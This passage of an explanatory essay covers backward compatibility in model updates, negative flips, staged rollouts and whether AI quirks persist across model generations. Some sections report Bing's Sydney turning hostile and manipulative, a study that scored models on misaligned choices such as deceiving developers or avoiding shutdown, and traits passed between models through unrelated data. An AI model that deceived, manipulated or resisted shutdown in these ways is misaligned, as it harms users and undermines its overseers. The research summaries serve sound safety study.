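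The same penalty worked badly on the larger networks that Yan and colleagues tested. It cut negative flips only from 6.44% to 5.72% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and raised them from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist, another such collection. *Focal distillation* worked much better. It trains the new model to reproduce the old model's scores for every possible label, with extra weight on the pictures the old model got right.

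Later methods deal with harder updates. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that gain new categories, which crowd the old ones. Its method gives the new categories a head start during training and removes it afterwards, so the old categories keep a wider safety margin. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains a small add-on for a new language model. Where the add-on already predicts the next piece of text correctly, it learns from the new model, and elsewhere it learns from the old one.

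| Update | Negative flips: ordinary training | Negative flips: compatible training | Error rate: ordinary | Error rate: compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image network trained again (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44% | 2.35% | 30.29% | 30.47% |
| Image network with added categories (Ricci and colleagues) | 9.15% | 6.09% | 32.88% | 32.76% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, everyday reasoning (Echterhoff and colleagues) | 10.27% | 6.10% | 27.09% | 20.47% |
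| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, school mathematics (Echterhoff and colleagues) | 2.01% | 1.97% | 69.98% | 73.01% |

Accuracy fell slightly in the first row and improved in the next two. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that their add-on combined knowledge from the two Llama models. The last row shows that the approach works poorly when the old model is weak. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, so the new model had little to learn from it, and accuracy fell by 3 points with almost no reduction in flips.

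Averaging the answers of several models also reduces flips. Yan and colleagues got them down to 1.70% this way, but the combined system was about 16 times as large. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes a method for language tasks that averages the models' weights to make a single model. This reduced flips equally well without increasing the compute needed to run the model.

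### How compatibility can preserve a quirk

A new model that copied the old one exactly would cause no negative flips, but it would also correct nothing. Focal distillation trains the new model to copy mainly the old model's successes, but a successful answer can contain a quirk. The chatty language model's answers may be correct after the opening pleasantries, and a method that rewards the new model for matching those answers word by word would teach it the pleasantries too.

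The penalty that Bansal and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it compares the new model's output with the right answer, not with the old model's output. They rejected imitation partly because it also copies the old model's mistakes. But on Yan and colleagues' image networks, a penalty that doesn't imitate the old model was much less effective than imitation. A builder may therefore have to choose between fewer flips and a correction that copies fewer of the old model's mistakes.

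Echterhoff and colleagues favour even more copying. They argue that if the new model can't answer a question correctly, it should at least make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have learned to cope with that mistake. This helps existing users, but it preserves behaviour that a later builder might want to change. They also warn that their method could pass on the old model's biases. Hardt's regularised retraining, by contrast, steadily reduces the starting model's influence.

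A builder who knows about a quirk can edit it out of the old model's answers before training on them. That doesn't help with quirks nobody has identified yet.

### Keeping the old version for longer

Customers can't retrain a provider's model, but they can decide when to adopt a new one by requesting a specific version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends combining this with an automatic gate that blocks a new version until it passes the customer's own tests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds "canary" tests, which check for characteristic behaviours to reveal changes in manner as well as losses of accuracy. A gate should also compare individual answers. Verint rejected any replacement for Claude 3 Haiku that lowered the overall rate of correct answers, but that rate can hide negative flips, which are questions the old model answered correctly and the new one gets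 wrong.

Staying on a dated version only postpones the work, and it can cause a failure of its own when the provider retires that version. Kim found a few projects that broke because they had requested a dated version and nobody was watching for its shutdown. Judging by Kim's figures, longer notice probably helps, but only if the right person sees it. Some developers learned of a retirement from an error message. Kim notes that an email to the account holder is useless if the account belongs to a contractor, and recommends putting the warning in the API's responses.

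Providers could also keep retired models running. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) propose using the old model as a backup for risky cases. They looked for signs that a new model was about to fail at a task its predecessor had got right. On multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, the best sign was the new model's low confidence. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two models' probabilities for the same text helped more often. No sign worked best for every update. The comparison also requires running both models and reading their internal probabilities, which customers of a closed model usually can't do in full.

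Restoring an old model also restores its faults. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, its excessive agreeableness returned along with its warmth. Reverting can also break things that worked with the new model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements, while reverting lost 21.8% of the new model's. We would expect some difference whenever the new model is better. In the example of 1,000 cases, upgrading loses 40 of 900 correct answers (4.4%), and reverting loses 70 of 930 (7.5%).

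### Releasing a correction in stages

A builder can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few customers first. This works best for faults that appear quickly and that those customers recognise as faults. People liked OpenAI's sycophantic update in a small trial, so the trial did not prevent its release. A small trial can also miss rare faults. If an update causes one serious failure in 10,000 uses, a trial of 5,000 uses has about a 61% chance of showing none.

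How the builder divides the trial also matters. If 10% of customers get the new model for all their requests, each of them can adjust to one consistent version. Sending 10% of every customer's requests to the new model means that each customer's software has to handle both versions at once. This second method causes failures for every customer whose program deletes the old model's chatty first line, with no simple fix.

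Small updates may be easier to absorb than large ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that major overhauls could severely disrupt existing prompts, while minor updates within a model generation tended to be more stable. But each small update requires its own round of testing, and customers who skip a round may still face a large change later.

### Layers and promises

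Many developers try to protect their software with a layer between the application and the model. The application sends requests to the layer, which passes them to a model, so in principle a developer can replace the model in one place. But Kim found that developers whose applications already had a layer were about as late to leave a retired model as those without one (70% versus 72%). Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller but doesn't get it done on time.

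A layer may not even make the fix smaller. The typical migration added 20 lines in applications that already had a layer and 8 in those without one. The 20 lines were few only in comparison with the 164 that developers typically added when they built a layer during the migration. Applications with layers may be larger, so these figures can't show what a layer would save in any one application.

A layer that only swaps model names also leaves the prompt unchanged. For Verint's main replacement model, Casey and colleagues only had to add some examples of correctly formatted output to the old prompt. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), by contrast, the developers of an application called Tursio found that loosely worded prompts had worked with GPT-4, but newer models needed more structure. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. A layer could do more by cleaning up the format of replies. In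 Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, ignoring surface differences removed nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's average decline, though the developer would still have to know which differences were harmless.

Providers can also publish a description of how their models should behave, so that developers know which features are intentional and which might change. But developers may ignore a warning, as other programmers ignored the comment Google's engineers wrote about GoodFastHash. Enforcing a promise in software is more useful. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends structured output modes, which can guarantee that a reply follows an agreed format. But a provider can't easily correct a feature after promising to keep it, so it should promise only what it expects to want for years.

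### Varying what nobody should rely on

Internet engineers have a way to stop some dependencies from forming in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. When two programs connect, one lists the features it supports, and the other should ignore any it doesn't recognise. Some faulty software refuses the connection instead. Nobody notices as long as all the features are familiar, so the faulty software may be in use everywhere by the time engineers want to introduce a new one.

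*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves a set of meaningless values that programs can include in their lists. An earlier draft, *Applying GREASE to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2019), explains that programs pick these values at random, so software that can't tolerate unfamiliar values fails before the mistake becomes widespread. Software that follows the rules ignores the extra values, so it is unaffected.

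A language model provider could similarly vary features that don't affect the meaning of an answer, such as the opening phrase, the style of bullet points or the order of labelled fields. A programmer who wrote code to delete the first line would discover the problem during testing. The variation would have to be frequent. If 1% of answers opened differently, a programmer who tried 20 requests would have about an 18% chance of seeing one, so the program would probably pass its tests and then fail about once in every hundred uses. If 20% of answers opened differently, the chance of seeing one during testing would be about 99%.

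Even harmless variation has drawbacks. A program that compares two replies word for word becomes harder to test, and people who like a chatbot's steady manner may find the changes irritating. Varying the substance would be worse. A self-driving car that yielded at random, for example, would be dangerous. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned Marvin's weaknesses more easily when its mistakes followed a fixed rule than when they were partly random. Making a model's errors less regular would therefore prevent people from relying on the pattern, but it would also make the model harder to use well.

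As a compromise, a builder could offer a test mode with a lot of variation alongside a steadier model for everyday use. Developers could run their software against the test mode before releasing it, though those who depend most carelessly on a model's habits are probably the least likely to do so.

Deliberate variation has to start early, because once thousands of programs delete the first line, varying that line breaks them just as a partial correction would.

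### Correct early, correct gradually or leave it alone?

Suppose the company with the chatty model has 5,000 customers whose programs delete the opening line, and expects to sell the model for three more years. Retraining costs $50,000. Each customer would spend $200 on changing its code, and a customer caught unprepared would lose another $600 to faults. The company has three options now, and had a fourth two years ago:

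- *Correct at once.* All 5,000 customers are unprepared, so the total cost is $50,000 plus 5,000 × $800, or $4,050,000.
- *Correct gradually.* The company offers both versions for a year, which costs it $200,000. A fifth of the customers still miss the deadline and suffer the faults. The total is $1,850,000, plus one more year of the quirk.
- *Leave it alone.* Customers put up with the quirk for all three years.
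- *Correct early.* Two years ago only 100 customers had adapted. Correcting the model at once would have cost $50,000 plus 100 × $800, or $130,000.

The best choice depends on how much harm the quirk does to each customer in a year.

| Option | Total cost if harm is $10 a year | If $300 a year | If $600 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | $4,050,000 | $4,050,000 | $4,050,000 |
| Correct gradually | $1,900,000 | $3,350,000 | $4,850,000 |
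| Leave it alone | $150,000 | $4,500,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Correct early (no longer possible) | $130,000 | $130,000 | $130,000 |

With these numbers, the company should leave the quirk alone if it does less than $185 of harm per customer a year, and correct it gradually if the harm is between $185 and $440. Above $440, the company should correct it immediately, because another year of the quirk costs more than the disruption a gradual change would avoid. A fault that puts people in danger can justify an immediate correction even if it affects few customers, as with Waymo's cars and school buses.

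The figures leave out negative flips, which strengthen the case for leaving a harmless quirk alone. If retraining makes 4% of answers newly wrong, customers may lose more from those than they gain from a shorter greeting. An instruction to suppress the greeting might avoid retraining, but it would still break the programs that delete the first line.

Early correction looks like good value in the table because the figures are calculated as if the company knew it would have 5,000 customers. With that knowledge, it should have corrected any quirk that did more than about $9 of harm per customer a year. If it had seen only a one-in-ten chance of attracting that many customers, and otherwise expected almost none, the threshold would have been about $87.

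## Could today's quirks last for generations of AI systems?

The company with the chatty model only had to plan three years ahead, but several writers on advanced AI argue that early choices could outlast every model now in use. They mostly write about values, beliefs and institutions, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a quirk like opening with a pleasantry.

### Preserving a goal on purpose

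Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the boldest claim, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers then set up an institution with a particular goal and the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue that goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

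The institution would first have to preserve its goal. It could store whole AI minds that understand the goal, with many copies of each. If a stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping, a computer that keeps three copies and takes the majority gets the bit wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, the error rate falls to about 1 in 100,000.

The institution would also have to stay faithful to the goal. Human organisations drift as their members age, die and change their minds, but the institution could regularly reset its AI workers to a tested state. For hard decisions, it could consult a fresh copy of the original AI. The institution would hold off rivals by controlling far more loyal AI systems than anyone else.

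Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about memory and defence solid, but they are less sure about faithfulness, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen goal, and because the system's values might shift as it learns. They argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it.

An institution like this would look for drift and reverse it, but a quirk usually has no such defender. Some users defended GPT-4o, though they had no control over the model. A quirk that nobody protects lasts only while people fail to notice it, can't remove it, or find it easier to tolerate than to fix.

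An institution could still preserve a quirk by accident. If it kept returning its AI workers to one tested version, it would also keep any habits the testers had overlooked.

### A belief that confirms itself

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a belief could persist without anyone intending it. A chatbot learns what its users believe and repeats it to them. The users treat its answer as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the chatbot then learns from their increased confidence.

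In their model, one chatbot and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. The chatbot gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.11. One unit of confidence in the chatbot adds 0.11 to each person's confidence, and each person passes 0.11 of that back, so the chatbot gets back 100 × 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.21 units. After 50 rounds, the original unit has grown to nearly 14,000. New evidence arrives too slowly to outweigh this growth, so the group stays with whatever its earliest, noisiest evidence suggested. If both weights are 0.09, only 0.81 units come back each round, so the early error fades and the group finds the right answer.

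The condition looks easy to meet with millions of users only if the chatbot keeps adding up their confidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less when the group is large. If the chatbot averaged its 100 users, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, meaning people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than its users also weaken the loop.

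The researchers also simulated the loop with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. It played 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. After 200 rounds, the group had converged near one end of the range of opinion on each of four topics. But every participant was the same model, told to trust an expert, so the result may reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano behaves more than how people do.

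The third part of the study uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models on a public website over about a year. The researchers measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. By their main measure, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They also looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. The trend in variety turned downwards each time. To check that this wasn't just because different people were using the site, they followed the most active 1% of users. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

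This is weak evidence for the loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, so people may have written different messages for reasons unrelated to its training on users' opinions. Less variety in what people write also doesn't mean they hold false beliefs, and one year of data can't show that a change is permanent. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred.

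### Institutions that no longer need people

People have prompted many corrections of AI systems by complaining, going to court or pressing a regulator to act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think this pressure could weaken.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has encouraged them to provide education and political rights. Businesses need workers, who are also their customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Even a harmful ideology needs living people to spread it.

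If AI did most of this work, people could still vote and boycott companies, but with less effect. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence the rules, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize control.

The argument is about human influence in general, but it also implies that a quirk could last a long time if it annoys nobody who can demand a change. For example, suppose one company's AI buyer and another's AI seller exchange 20 needless messages before every deal. Each company pays slightly more for computing, and no customer has to read the messages.

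*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress would also bring frequent new models, and any particular quirk could disappear with each one. The scenarios therefore give more reason to expect that some quirks will go uncorrected in the future than that today's quirks will survive.

### First impressions of how an AI should behave

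*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) covers broader features than verbal habits. It uses "character" to mean the stable dispositions that affect how an AI system acts in ethically significant situations, such as how honest or obedient it is.

They think more than one kind of AI character could sustain itself. If people first meet AI systems that refuse unethical requests, they may be horrified by one that doesn't. If they first meet systems that do anything legal, they may come to see AI as just a tool, and companies will build what people expect. Regulation could reinforce either outcome. Staff may also resist changing their company's approach, and each generation of models will help build the next.

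OpenAI set a small precedent when it let feedback from GPT-4o's admirers influence the personality of its later models. But MacAskill and Davidson offer no measurements. To support their claim that public opinion is malleable, they cite past changes in attitudes to nuclear power and the pesticide DDT, which also suggest that a first impression can be overturned.

The main objection they consider is that competition will decide what character AI systems have, whatever companies choose today. They accept that competition greatly narrows companies' choices but think it leaves room for differences that users don't much care about. It puts even less pressure on behaviour in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis. The same reasoning applies to quirks, since a company has a strong incentive to correct one that loses customers but very little to look for one that appears once in a million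 conversations.

### The goblins in GPT-5.5

A quirk can also reach a new model through its training text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case that lasted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

After GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and investigators found that most of the mentions were in responses to people who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. Those responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

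The cause was a reward that OpenAI used to train the Nerdy personality. The reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI also used some of the model's answers as examples for further training, and later found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had given GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. For its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid them.

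OpenAI released several models in under six months, and the quirk survived because the training process passed it from one to the next. No user had adapted to the goblins in a way that made them hard to remove, so the world around the models had not locked the quirk in. The correction was also simple once OpenAI knew what to look for, since a filter can easily find the word "goblin".

### Stories about AI

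Public text can carry a model's behaviour between companies too. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile or manipulative. Users posted the conversations and journalists wrote about them, which made the text available for training other models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting are enough to make Llama 3.1 405B, a different company's model, behave similarly. It doesn't do so without the prompting, however, and companies now usually train their public models not to act this way.

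In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varying only the text about AI. Two of the models were also trained on synthetic documents, about 1% of their training text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

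| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI therefore affected how these models chose, but developers could override that effect fairly easily. Adding 1% of favourable text did much more than removing the 9% of documents the filter had flagged. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the favourable text only in the last tenth of this training, and scores on standard tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

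The differences also persisted through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on favourable stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on unfavourable stories also did better than the ordinary one after this later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not hold for a large model acting on its own.

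### Traits that no word filter can find

A filter can remove stories about Sydney, but some traits seem to pass from one model to another through text that never mentions them. In experiments published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a "teacher" model told to love cats wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers then named cats as its favourite animal more often. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

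Subliminal learning appears to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. In one test, a student model whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. When the researchers left out the short standard instruction that had preceded every training example, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they adjusted the whole model instead of an add-on.

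*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models, each learning from the one before. Most of the loss came at the first step. After that, the trait's effect on behaviour kept an average of 86% of its strength per generation up to the fifth, and 93% per generation from there to the tenth. At those rates, the effect in the tenth generation is about 38% as strong as in the first student. A measurement of the trait inside the models fell more slowly, to about 77%. A model could therefore carry more of a trait than its behaviour shows.

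At a constant rate of 86%, only about 26% of the behavioural effect would have remained. The experiment covered three selected chains of models, too few to tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or level off. The paper also cites a proof that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher can't move the student away from it, whatever the training text is about. A new model trained from scratch doesn't share those starting weights, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

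Companies often train models on longer and more useful text from other models, a practice called distillation. *Imprinting* (2026) examines whether this can change a student model's behaviour outside the subject it is learning. The researchers had three teacher models answer science and mathematics questions. One was ordinary, one was inclined to accept harmful requests and one was inclined to avoid them. The researchers kept only correct answers and gave each student the same questions, so the training text contained no harmful requests or refusals for a filter to catch.

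Working habits can also pass between models. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a smaller coding agent trained on records of its work. The student inherited every type of action the teacher used but varied its actions less. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher might help the student succeed, but the evidence is slight. Successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, compared with 19.3% for failed attempts. Anthropic has since shut down Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these habits have outlasted the service that produced them.

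### Would replacement remove them?

The simplest argument against lasting quirks is that companies often replace their models within months. The goblins show that a new model can inherit a quirk, but each replacement gives the company another chance to find the quirk and weakens whatever carries over from the old model.

In Hardt's model, the number of years fresh text takes to remove a habit depends on how much of the training text is fresh and how often companies release models. The table assumes that each model learns only from the latest text, that human writers don't pick up the habit, and that nobody removes it deliberately.

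| Share of training text written by the previous model | Models until at least half the habit is gone | With a new model every 6 months | With a new model every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 90% | 7 | 3.5 years | 35 years |
| 99% | 69 | 34.5 years | 345 years |

Slower replacement therefore matters most when models write nearly all the text. That could happen if AI systems mostly dealt with one another and builders trained new models on records of those exchanges. Even then, the bottom row shows what happens if nobody corrects the habit. A builder who noticed it could filter it out, add text that counteracts it or start with older human writing.

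Competition is a second reason for quirks to fade, because a company that keeps an irritating one may lose customers to a rival. It is less likely to remove quirks that people enjoy, and MacAskill and Davidson note that it might even favour flattery. Rivals that train on one another's output may also share faults. If there were only one provider, customers could not switch, but that provider could correct a quirk everywhere at once.

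AI also makes it cheaper to rewrite software that depends on a model. Correcting the chatty model had a fixed benefit and cost $200 per customer, so it was worthwhile only below 4,750 customers. If a coding agent cut the cost to $5 per customer, that limit would rise to 190,000. The saving would remain even if models were replaced more slowly or there were fewer providers. But a coding agent can't retrain a person's habits or renegotiate a contract, and the long replacement of the old mortgage credit score involved much more than changing code.

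Even when AI systems are cheap to rewrite, their quirks may also last because the systems have adapted to one another. Trivedi and colleagues imagine booking agents that reserve several restaurant tables for each customer and cancel the extras late. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. A booking agent that stopped making extra reservations would then leave its own customers without tables, and a restaurant that stopped overbooking would have empty tables. Either system could change its behaviour in a second, at almost no cost, but neither would gain by changing first.

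This is the most plausible route to a lasting quirk, because new models would learn the same behaviour from their situation, even without old training text or expensive software. The behaviour would be hard to sustain if a few companies supplied most of the agents and could agree to stop, or if a regulator banned phantom bookings. It would last longer among many independent systems with nobody responsible for the whole.

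### What to look for

A builder could test whether a quirk is inherited by training two successors from scratch on the same data, except with the old model's output removed for one of them. The case for persistence would be stronger if the quirk appeared only in the successor trained on the old output, and then survived several more generations and the usual corrections. It would be weaker if the quirk vanished at the first full retraining. OpenAI could provide a simpler test by reporting how often its later models mention goblins, and whether the mentions return when it stops filtering for them.

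Qiu and colleagues propose testing the loop between chatbots and beliefs with randomised experiments, which AI companies are in the best position to run. A company could give some users a model trained on recent conversations and others an otherwise identical model trained without them. If opinions narrowed more in the first group and stayed narrow after its users switched to the other model, that would be much better evidence than WildChat provides. If the groups did not differ, or the difference soon faded, the loop would look too weak to lock anything in.

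Evidence on whether quirks persist when AI systems deal with one another would have to come from attempts to correct those quirks. If a builder withdrew an improvement because other companies' agents kept exploiting it or could not cope with it, and new versions of those agents behaved the same way, that would be evidence that quirks persist. If the agents instead adjusted within days and nobody asked for the old behaviour back, that would suggest that automation makes quirks easier to remove.
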